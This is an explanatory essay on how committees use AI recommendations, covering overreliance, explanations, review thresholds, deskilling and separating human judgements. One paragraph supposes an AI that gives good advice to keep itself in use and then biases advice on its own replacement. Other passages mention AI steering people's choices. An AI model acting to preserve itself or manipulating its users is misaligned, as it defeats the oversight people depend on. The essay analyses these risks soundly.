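The hospital's question asks for a forecast, and the highest correlation comes from a study of forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Part of this correlation reflects outcomes that nobody could have foreseen. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome,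 so two forecasters who answered 60% to every question would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any particular misconception. The models were also much older than those of late 2026.

With correlations from 0.34 to 0.77, three members who each adopt a different model's answer bring the committee the equivalent of 1.2 to 1.8 independent opinions. If they all adopted the same model's answer, they would bring only one.

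Errors that models share do not always spread to the people who use them. Spiro looked at 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. People's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but movement towards the true outcomes explained the shift. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also more accurate than these models, so they had little reason to copy them, though members of a hospital committee might have more reason to do so.

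### Whether people discount an AI's views

People show some resistance to views they think come from an AI. After the naming game, each participant reviewed nine exchanges, guessed whether the partner in each was a person or an AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. After controlling for the description's length and its similarity to the participant's own and the group's, Chen and colleagues found that willingness was about 0.46 points lower when participants thought the partner was an AI.

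This resistance weakened as the share of agents grew. In the group with 75% agents it reversed, and people were 0.88 points more willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. They seem to have conformed without being convinced, because they agreed less with their group's final description than people in the group with few agents did. The 75% group had only six people, so the reversal rests on at most 54 ratings.

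The resistance may also be partly an illusion. A participant might have guessed that a machine wrote "two triangles above a square" because they found it unhelpful, rather than disliking it because they thought a machine wrote it.

Knowing that a message comes from an AI also doesn't necessarily make people less likely to be persuaded by it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Both findings could be true, since someone can be reluctant to copy an AI's wording and still believe its facts.

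People can discount an AI's view only if they know it comes from an AI. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, put 905 people into three-person teams for ten-minute text discussions. Some teams included one or two AI teammates, which the researchers did not reveal until the end. Participants had limited ability to identify the AI teammates. Those with a contrarian manner made people feel less safe to speak up and lowered the quality of discussion, while supportive ones improved it. These effects remained after the researchers controlled for how well each participant could spot the AI.

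When a committee openly gives an AI system a seat, its members know which contributions come from it. They lose that knowledge when a member consults an AI system privately. If the finance director repeats a claim she got from a model the night before, her colleagues take it as her own and trust it as much as they trust her.

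## Why people fail to catch wrong AI recommendations

Group members who know that a recommendation comes from an AI system may still be unable to tell that it is wrong. To catch an error, someone has to notice a possible problem, verify it, judge whether it makes the recommendation wrong, and act.

Suppose the head nurse notices that the AI's case for the scanner never mentions staff. She checks with the personnel office and learns that radiographer posts usually stay vacant for nine months. She then has to judge whether this makes the scanner the worse project or only delays its benefits. Finally, she has to raise the problem and persuade enough colleagues to change their votes.

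The committee misses the error if any step fails. If each of the four steps succeeds 84% of the time when the earlier ones have, the committee catches about half of all errors (0.84^4 ≈ 0.50). Making one step perfect would raise this to 59%.

### Where each step fails

People are less likely to notice an error in a proposal that reads well. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), which covers research on how companies choose new products, warns that evaluators can mistake the polish of AI-written ideas for quality. People rely more on such surface signs when they have many proposals to review. A missing fact is especially hard to notice because the text contains no false statement to spot.

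Checking an AI's answer takes time, and people tend to skip it when it is as much work as doing the task themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading-comprehension experiment in which people could check an AI's answer by doing the reading themselves or by studying the AI's summary and explanation. The two methods were equally hard, and people accepted the answer without doing either. A committee that receives a 40-page analysis the evening before a one-hour meeting is in a similar position. Some of the information it needs to check the analysis may not exist yet, such as how many patients a scanner will treat in 2034.

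A member who finds a discrepancy may decide that the mistake is her own. This is often reasonable if the AI is right far more often than she is, but it can lead her to dismiss good evidence.

A group member may also notice an error, be sure of it, and still say nothing. Each member may assume that someone else has checked the staffing, or that the supplier will be held responsible for the result. Members may also stay quiet because objecting prolongs the meeting and being wrong is embarrassing.

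Groups should notice more errors than individuals, because only one member has to spot the problem. If each of five members independently has a 20% chance of noticing an error, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. So one might expect groups to correct an AI system more often than individuals do.

### Groups and individuals in the recidivism experiment

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, found the opposite. They asked online workers to predict whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend within two years. Participants saw eight facts about each defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that several US states have used. After practice cases with feedback, they judged six more cases and earned $0.40 for each correct prediction.

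In the experiment, 93 people worked alone and 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three. The groups discussed each case in a chat and had to reach a consensus.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed COMPAS overall | 60% | 73% |
| Followed it when it was wrong (overreliance) | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected it when it was right (underreliance) | 37% | 24% |
| Made a correct final prediction | 55.3% | 57.8% |

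The difference in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. Groups avoided some mistakes by following COMPAS more often, but they also made others.

Groups were no better than individuals at telling the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones. Individuals rejected 47% of the wrong predictions and 37% of the right ones, a gap of 10 points. Groups rejected fewer of both, 32% and 24%, a gap of 8 points.

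How groups settled disagreements might explain most of this. When members could not convince each other, some groups followed the COMPAS prediction. Suppose every member judged cases as the average individual did, groups of three followed their majority, and pairs who disagreed adopted the COMPAS prediction. With 49 groups of three and 43 pairs, overreliance would be 65% and underreliance 23%, close to the actual figures. This calculation is rough because it treats members' judgements as independent, but it shows that groups can rely more on an AI system even if no member trusts it more. If the hospital committee splits two to two and then goes with the AI, it in effect gives the AI the casting vote.

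The chat logs also show that many groups began their discussion with COMPAS's prediction and that some members cited it to support their own view. Groups relied on COMPAS less when their members differed in how much weight they gave to a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge, but these groups were no more accurate.

The one benefit of discussion was that people felt more confident when they correctly rejected a wrong prediction. They rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5 in groups and 3.81 alone. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it suggests that agreement among colleagues can help people stand by a correct override.

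The experiment only partly supports the idea that groups shift responsibility to an AI system. When the final prediction was correct, group members gave COMPAS more credit, and themselves less, than individuals did. But when the prediction was wrong, groups and individuals blamed COMPAS about equally.

COMPAS was right on only 56.7% of the cases the researchers used, so it was hardly a superior member of the group. The participants were also strangers working for small sums, and 22 of the 93 individuals had first waited for a group that never formed. A hospital committee with an AI system that is right 90% of the time might behave differently.

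### When an explanation replaces checking

People may read the explanation for an AI recommendation instead of checking the recommendation, even though the explanation should make checking easier. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on this with MIT Solve, an organisation that supports social ventures. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 real proposals on health equity should advance to the next round. They worked without AI, with only a recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale.

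Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those without it. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on subjective grounds, screeners who saw a rationale followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation. The results were similar for experts and non-experts.

A 2026 revision of the study compared the screeners' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. Recommendations improved the decisions only when they came without rationales, Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. Rationales made screeners particularly likely to follow recommendations to reject, including wrong ones. According to *Innovating with Generative AI*, screeners who saw rationales also paid less attention to the proposals, and the effect was strongest in borderline cases, where human judgement would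 have been most useful.

A "wrong" rejection in this study is one that the expert panel disagreed with. Nobody knows whether the ventures would have succeeded, so the panel may sometimes have been mistaken.

Some screeners did use the rationales critically. In the 2025 version, when the AI recommended rejection for factual reasons, screeners who clicked more on those recommendations overrode them more often, especially when there was a rationale. But they may have clicked more because they already doubted the recommendations.

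Other recent experiments found that explanations change how people feel or where they look more than they improve decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written explanations made people rely somewhat more on AI predictions but did not substantially change people's accuracy, however persuasive the text was. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking on people reviewing an AI system's advice on shift plans. When the advice came with an explanation, they looked more at the explanation and less at the plan they were supposed to check. They welcomed the explanations but accepted about as much advice as they did without them. According to DHInsights (2026), a *Nature Medicine* study of doctors and laypeople assessing images of skin lesions found that explanations can do more harm than good in some situations.

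Explanations may fail to help people catch wrong recommendations because they have two opposite effects. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people AI advice on classifying prices, with or without an explanation. Explanations made the system seem more transparent, which directly reduced how often people abandoned a correct answer for a wrong recommendation. But seeming more transparent also made people trust the system's competence more and see it as more responsible for the decision, and both changes were associated with accepting more wrong recommendations. Participants worked alone, whereas a committee can also divide responsibility among its members.

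*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps people verify the answer. Suppose an AI system claims that a maze has a way out. People could check this by following a highlighted path, but not by reading a list of the maze's features that influenced the system.

Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from earlier research. Explanations allowed people to verify the answer in five of them, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, people did better with AI help, with or without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves and already knew the results.

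Their argument suggests that the hospital committee should ask for a count of patients on the waiting list, with its date and source, because members have no way to check a phrase like "strong regional demand." A correct count would not settle how many patients the scanner will treat, but it would let members test one of the estimate's main assumptions.

*Innovating with Generative AI* goes further and suggests that companies withhold rationales when people screen many proposals. That seems reasonable for a first round, but the hospital committee also has to explain its decision to patients. Explanations also sometimes help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed an experiment on spotting deceptive texts and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved decisions. So an organisation should test whether explanations make its own reviewers more accurate, not just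 whether the reviewers like them.

### Reviewers who are less accurate than the AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences using Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone:

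| Results included | Human and AI together, compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 |
| Tasks of creating content | +0.19 (possibly by chance) |
| Humans better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the humans | −0.54 |

When a committee's AI member is more accurate than its human members, the group can make worse decisions than the AI would alone. In one set of experiments, an AI was right 73% of the time at detecting fake hotel reviews, while people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help. People did better than the AI at classifying pictures of birds, with 81% accuracy against the AI's 73%, and with its help they reached 90%.

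In over 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, people made the final decision. They suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. People who cannot spot a fake review are unlikely to notice when the AI has misjudged one.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. These averages cover very different experiments, and some combinations of people and AI did much better than others. The experiments are also fairly old as of late 2026.

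That average may hide a difference between people who learned whether they had been right and people who did not. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the same 74 papers, of which only ten included conditions with feedback on the outcome. When people had explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), perhaps because people could learn which explanations went with wrong answers.

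The positive result comes from only 24 of the 370 effects, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. None of the studies directly compared people with and without feedback. But if Berger and colleagues are right, explanations should be more useful to staff who check invoices and soon learn which were fraudulent than to the hospital committee, which gets little feedback.

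### When errors are rare

Checking can do more harm than good when the AI is rarely wrong, as it did for the committee that took 100 decisions. Let e be the AI's error rate, d the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch, and f the share of right ones that they reject. With two options, the earlier condition for useful checking becomes

e × d > (1 − e) × f

Suppose that reviewers catch half of the wrong recommendations and reject 5% of the right ones. Whether they help depends on the system they are reviewing:

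| Out of 1,000 recommendations | AI wrong 2% of the time | AI wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Overrides that help | 10 | 100 |
| Right recommendations | 980 | 800 |
| Overrides that harm | 49 | 40 |
| Accuracy without review | 98.0% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy with review | 94.1% | 86.0% |

The reviewers are equally skilled in both columns. They help only if the AI's error rate is above about 9%. With the better system, they would do harm even if they caught all 20 errors, because they would still reject 49 correct recommendations. If they caught half of the errors, they would help only if they rejected fewer than about 1% of the correct recommendations. An organisation that improves its AI system may therefore also have to change how it reviews recommendations.

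Overrides help even less when there are more than two options, because a committee that correctly rejects a recommended scanner might still choose another bad project.

### Why groups stop listening to objections

In the example with the better system, reviewers object to 59 recommendations, and 10 of those objections (17%) are correct. With the weaker system, they object to 140, and 100 of those objections (71%) are correct. A group that learns from experience will therefore take objections less seriously as its AI system improves.

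Suppose the hospital committee makes ten decisions a year with the better system. Over ten years, it can expect about six objections, one of them justified. If the first four or five turn out mistaken, members will probably stop listening before anyone raises the justified one. People who expect their colleagues to ignore them also have less reason to check recommendations, and they may lose the skill to do so.

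The committee's experience can also be misleading, because members learn mainly from the objections they overrule. If they overrule the AI's objection and the project goes well, everyone sees that the AI was wrong. If they accept the objection and cancel the project, they may never learn whether the AI was right.

Ignoring most objections would be sensible if all mistakes did equal harm. But if a wrong recommendation does H times as much harm as rejecting a right one, review reduces total harm when

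e × d × H > (1 − e) × f

For the AI that is wrong 2% of the time, this requires H to be above 4.9. Rejecting a good machine might delay treatment by a few months, but buying one that gives patients too much radiation could kill them. With harms this unequal, review would be worthwhile even though it makes the committee wrong more often.

Only some errors need to be this serious. If 19 of the 20 errors are as harmful as a wrongful rejection and one is 200 times as harmful, the average error is about 11 times as harmful, well above the threshold. But this assumes reviewers are as likely to catch the serious error as the others. If they mostly catch minor errors, the average overstates the benefit of review.

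A committee can also review each objection before rejecting the AI's recommendation. If the reviewer has a 90% chance of judging each of the 59 objections correctly, they would uphold 9 of the 10 justified objections and about 5 of the 49 mistaken ones. The committee would then make about 4 fewer mistakes than the AI alone, instead of 39 more. But the reviewer needs to look at different evidence from the objector to avoid repeating the same mistake.

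### Errors that favour one side

The calculations so far use a single error rate, which doesn't show whether the errors are random or skewed. Random errors favour different sides from one decision to the next, while skewed errors tend to favour a particular product, group or outcome. People can miss skewed errors when the overall record is good.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations on hospital purchases, and the company that owns it also sells medical equipment. The company's products are among the options in 40 of the decisions, and the system recommends them every time. If they are the wrong choice in 20 of those cases and all the other recommendations are right, the system is right 98% of the time overall, but only half the time when its owner has an interest in the decision.

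If the hospital tested the system on 100 of these decisions, chosen at random, it would find about two errors. Even if it noticed that both favoured the owner, this would be weak evidence of bias, because two errors that were equally likely to help or hurt the owner would both help it a quarter of the time. The chance that all 20 errors would help the owner is about one in a million. So the hospital needs to count the errors and record who benefits from each one, and it may have to share records with other hospitals to see a pattern.

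In an experiment in *AI Watchdog* (2026), researchers had an AI system steer people's choices. Participants without any protection followed the steered recommendations 72% of the time, and half of them chose a hotel that was more expensive and lower-rated than the alternative. With one kind of timely warning, only 13% chose it. But none of the protections tested made people better at flagging the manipulation. This was a laboratory test, so it doesn't show how often companies skew advice in practice.

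Training can unintentionally skew an AI's advice. *Innovating with Generative AI* explains that if a company trains a screening system on the past decisions of a panel that undervalued unusual ideas, the system learns to undervalue them too. If the company then tests the system against the panel's decisions, wrong rejections will count as correct. The review recommends training on later results, such as sales, where they exist. For ideas that nobody built, it suggests having the AI make the strongest possible case for each one before people score it.

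COMPAS's errors in the recidivism experiment were skewed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it wrongly predicted that 44% of the Black defendants and 11% of the white defendants would. Reviewers can find this disparity only by comparing errors across many defendants, because neither a single case nor the overall accuracy of 56.7% shows it.

Groups relied on COMPAS more than individuals did, but this did not make their decisions more unequal. Individuals correctly judged about 48% of the Black defendants and about 62% of the white defendants, while groups correctly judged about 57% and 59%. Chiang and colleagues found no reliable difference between groups and individuals on four other measures of fairness, so the evidence that discussion can reduce a racial gap in accuracy is encouraging but limited.

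Past accuracy would be least informative if an AI system had aims of its own. For example, training might unintentionally give a system a tendency to keep itself in use. It could then give excellent advice on scanners and clinics for years, because good advice would help keep it in use. The committee could not use that record to predict what the system would recommend if the hospital asked whether to replace it with a competitor's. The committee can avoid this problem by having someone else analyze that question.

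## How reliance weakens the ability to check

In the hospital example, the head nurse could spot the missing radiographers because she had spent years filling rotas. If an AI system fills the rotas for the next ten years, her successor may not know how long such posts stay vacant. When an AI's recommendations are good, people have less reason to work cases out for themselves. With less practice, their judgment gets worse, which makes it more sensible for them to follow the AI.

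A small loss of skill can be enough to end people's influence on a group's decisions. In the earlier committee of five people and a more accurate AI member, the people are right in 71% of the cases where all five oppose the AI, so the committee should overrule it in those cases. If lack of practice lowers each person's competence from 65% to 60%, they are right in only 46% of those cases, and the committee should always follow the AI. The people's views then no longer affect any decision, even though the AI has not improved, so they have little reason to keep forming them.

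### The ironies of automation

The idea that reliance weakens the ability to check goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers often think of human operators as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. This leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than normal operation because something has already gone wrong, but the operator has spent months only watching.

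An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly in a few actions, but one who is out of practice makes it swing around the target and then can't tell whether a fault or their own clumsiness is causing the swings. Judgement suffers too, because people recall the knowledge it depends on less easily when they rarely use it. Bainbridge argues that they develop this knowledge only by acting and seeing the results.

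She also reports a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The same may be true of groups with AI members in 2026. Most of the people who review the AI systems' work learned to do that work without AI, so a test of human oversight today could overstate how well oversight will work in twenty years.

Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on something that rarely changes for more than about half an hour. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A committee that has to sign each AI analysis could likewise sign without noticing what it contains.

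The most serious irony Bainbridge describes is that an organisation installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can at most judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that if people must monitor decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed that they can follow, even if this is less efficient.

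Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure. Committees have more time than the operators she described, who may have seconds to act. But a committee with three weeks to examine a forecast still needs someone who knows what to look for.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The system switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it.

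The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so the fall may have had other causes. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from the waiting list. Hurried doctors might have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, perhaps partly because their first three months were unusually good. The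 number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

Budzyń and colleagues still found the decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex. They suspect that doctors who are used to AI help become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, the doctors may have lost attention more than skill, and attention might be easier to recover.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, reached a different result in Norway. They planned their study in advance and followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the differing results came from overlapping research teams.

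| Doctors, and what they had to find | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (polyps of at least 5 mm) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced (polyps of at least 5 mm) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Their detection rate looked higher afterwards than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor did each examination. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so their result is less certain. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards could have been between 24% lower and 12% higher. This range includes a modest loss, but not one as large as the Polish estimate of 31%. The two studies used different AI products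 and counted different growths, so neither refutes the other.

AI may even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 examinations without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The study covers 6,000 patients but only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could explain the gap.

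*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. That study's result is a good reason to measure how doctors perform without AI, but it does not establish that AI generally makes experienced doctors worse.

### Learning with language models

Most experiments with language models study learners, who are more like a committee's future reviewers than its current ones. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave 585 people 11 fraction problems. About half the people had access to GPT-5. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Those who had been given access, including some who never used it, solved 71% of these on average, compared with 77% for the others.

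In an earlier experiment the gap was 57% to 74%, and people who had been given the AI also skipped more problems. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few problems during the practice stage. The AI could hide a lack of ability at that stage, so the researchers probably kept more weak participants in the AI group. With this fault corrected, the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

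How people used the AI seems to matter more than whether they had it. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, those who asked for hints solved 76%, and those who said they had not used it solved 89%. All three groups had performed about equally well beforehand. However, people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn.

Trials that randomly assign the type of help avoid this problem. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes one with about 1,000 high-school students. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam than students who had no AI. Students with a version that gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice and had no detectable loss in the exam. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication while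 an AI assessed their attempts, and improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures.

Professionals can also learn less when they use AI with unfamiliar material. Fan cites an experiment in which software engineers who used AI to work with an unfamiliar programming library did not finish significantly faster and scored 17% lower on a later quiz. But *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students who studied with AI scored higher on a test, and that part of the gain remained a week later. According to Fan, the gains were concentrated among students who asked the AI to explain concepts, while students who had it write text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

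A person's work with AI can hide what they have failed to learn. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who had programmed without AI could accurately recall a line of their code straight afterwards, compared with 48% of those who had used it. A committee member who cannot remember what is in the analysis she submitted will struggle to defend or correct it.

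Fan does not claim that AI is eroding skills across the population. Companies' usage records show what people produce with AI but not what they could do alone, and the experiments that measure unaided ability are small.

### From one person to a whole organisation

An organisation can lose the ability to check an AI system's work even if none of its employees gets worse at checking. Suppose a hospital employs two senior analysts and four juniors, and the juniors learn the job by preparing patient forecasts. An AI system takes over the forecasts, and the hospital stops hiring juniors. The seniors can still spot a bad forecast, so nothing seems wrong until they retire ten years later and nobody can replace them.

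Each hospital might hope to hire analysts trained by another, but if they all do this, there will be no one to hire. Fan cites economic models in which automating entry-level work keeps juniors from learning skills that nobody writes down, and early studies that find that firms that adopt AI hire fewer juniors. It will take years to find out whether there are also fewer competent reviewers.

Juniors who use AI may learn less from their seniors. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study about junior software developers, 12 of 13 accounts described basic questions about how to write code disappearing because AI answers them. Seniors still hear questions about business rules and overall design. Having fewer basic questions to answer saves seniors time, but those questions can also show them what a junior has misunderstood.

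Written records could make up for some of this, unless the AI writes them too. If the hospital's AI drafts the forecast, the minutes and the summary that the next AI system will read, a new analyst can find out what the committee decided but perhaps not which assumptions people doubted. Eventually the hospital may be unable to make the decision without the AI, and its power to switch the system off would then be of little use.

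*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar argument to whole societies. Economies, states and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. If AI systems replace people in these roles, institutions could gradually stop responding to human needs, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

One objection is that people could use capable, loyal AI advisers to notice this and prevent it. They would also keep their votes and property, and could use both to protect themselves. But to benefit from a loyal adviser, people have to be able to tell whether it is loyal. The hospital committee has the same problem on a smaller scale. The colonoscopy and learning studies don't settle this dispute, because they measure individuals' skills, not how institutions treat people.

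### When losing a skill does harm

Societies have dropped many skills without obvious harm. Few drivers could look after a horse, and few accountants add up long columns by hand. An analyst who no longer makes her own forecasts may likewise be using her time better.

People can rely on a tool without keeping the skill it replaces if the tool fails visibly. A driver does not need to understand the engine to notice that the car has stopped. They can also do so if they have another way to check the result, such as counting the money in a till. Losing the skill becomes a problem when people need it to detect the tool's errors. For example, people who can no longer estimate patient numbers themselves may not notice when the tool's estimate is wrong, because it looks just like a right one.

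Suppose a committee member judges yes-or-no questions independently and keeps count of how often she disagrees with the AI. If the AI's accuracy falls by an amount d, her rate of disagreement rises by

(2c − 1) × d

where c is her own competence. If the AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, the change she sees depends on how good she is:

| Member's competence | Disagreement before | Disagreement after | Rise |
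|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 34% | 16 points |
| 65% | 38% | 44% | 6 points |
| 55% | 46% | 48% | 2 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | None |

A member with 55% competence would need about nine times as many cases to notice the change as one with 65%, and a member who is only guessing would never notice it. Outcomes would eventually reveal the problem, but the hospital waits years for them. A second AI system may miss the problem because it makes the same mistakes as the first.

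People may need to keep only some of the skills the old job required. The finance director does not have to calculate a forecast by hand, but she has to know which assumptions would change it. If Bainbridge is right about how people develop such knowledge, she cannot get it just by reading forecasts.

### Keeping people able to check

**Cases worked without AI.** Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A committee could similarly decide some live cases without AI, but it would make more mistakes. The five people in the earlier example are right 76.5% of the time without the AI and 90.7% with it, so deciding one case in ten without it would lower their overall accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points. Practising on old cases would avoid this loss but take extra time.

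The Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the decline, this unaided work was not enough to prevent it, possibly because a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out. Old cases with known outcomes would show the hospital's reviewers what they had missed, and other hospitals' purchases could supply more of these cases.

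Feedback can also teach people how far to trust the AI. In three studies with data on each task, Berger and colleagues found that participants came to follow a better-performing AI more closely when they had informative signals about it. Knowing how far to trust an AI is useful, but it doesn't replace practice at the task itself.

For juniors, the evidence better supports changing the kind of help they get. A hospital could have them write their own forecast for the AI to criticise. The criticism should be specific. In a trial of 329 students that Fan describes, the odds that they revised their work were about three times as high when the AI gave direct feedback as when it only prompted them to reflect.

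Members could take turns preparing an analysis without AI. This extends Bainbridge's idea of regular manual work to a group, but neither she nor the experiments above tested it. If five members share ten decisions a year, each prepares only two analyses. A committee might do better to have two members practice regularly than to give everyone too little practice.

A hospital could switch its AI system off for a day and see which decisions staff can still make. This would reveal missing skills and records, but it would not show whether staff can recognise a wrong recommendation from a system that seems to be working. A trainer could test that by putting errors into practice cases. Bainbridge recommends simulating rare events that the trainer knows about but the trainee doesn't. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she also recommends teaching general strategies. She warns against making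 the real system fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. Her advice draws on research with machine operators, so its value for committees is uncertain.

An organisation could keep a few experts whose job includes doing the analysis themselves. They would need a steady supply of cases, because an expert who only supervises loses practice like everyone else. The organisation would also have to test their skill under supervision and without AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined results from a mathematics platform after ChatGPT's release. On the kinds of problem that AI could easily do, students' retention fell relative to other problems in supervised tests but rose in unsupervised tests. Staff scores on an unsupervised online quiz could therefore rise while their skill declines.

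There is some evidence that tests without AI select the right people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests. Signs of relying on AI while practising were associated with slower improvement, except among users on the rosters of elite competitions. This fits the idea that AI-free qualifying contests select people who use AI to practise more rather than to do the practice for them. But it is only a correlation, and talented programmers may have improved quickly however they used AI.

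Keeping experts to check an AI's work is hardest to justify to a finance director when the AI works well, because the experts seem to have nothing to do. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice from real failures.

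## Forming human judgements before the AI is heard

Experts who stay in practice are still a poor check on an AI member if they read its recommendation before they think about the case. Suppose a hospital's analyst is right 70% of the time and its AI system 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If she works alone, the committee learns something from her whether or not she agrees with the AI. The chance that the AI is right rises from 90% to 95% if she agrees and falls to 79% if she disagrees.

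If she instead reads the recommendation first and would have endorsed it whatever it was, her agreement leaves the chance at 90%, and the committee learns nothing from it. Most people probably fall somewhere in between. If she adopts the AI's answer half the time and thinks for herself otherwise, her agreement raises the chance to only 92%.

This is hard to undo, because someone who has read a good argument for the scanner can't easily work out what she would have thought without reading it.

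### Four ways to separate the judgements

The simplest procedure is to collect private written judgements. The chair sends every member the same question and file. Each member writes down a choice, a level of confidence and the main reasons, without talking to the others or asking an AI system. The chair releases the AI's analysis only after collecting all the answers. Members can then change their minds, but their first answers stay on record.

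Delayed AI advice applies the same idea to one person. She decides, sees what the AI recommends, and then keeps or changes her answer.

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets a group revise its answers over several rounds. Members answer anonymously, a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and members answer again until their answers stop changing much. Anonymity makes it easier to contradict a senior colleague or to back down. The coordinator could add an AI member's estimate to the summary after the first round. Only the first-round answers would then be independent of the AI, and if the AI also wrote the summaries, it could steer the later rounds.

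A second person's judgement of the same case is independent evidence only if she has seen neither the AI's recommendation nor the first person's answer. If she has seen both, she is reviewing them, which can be useful but adds less new evidence.

### What people do with advice that comes late

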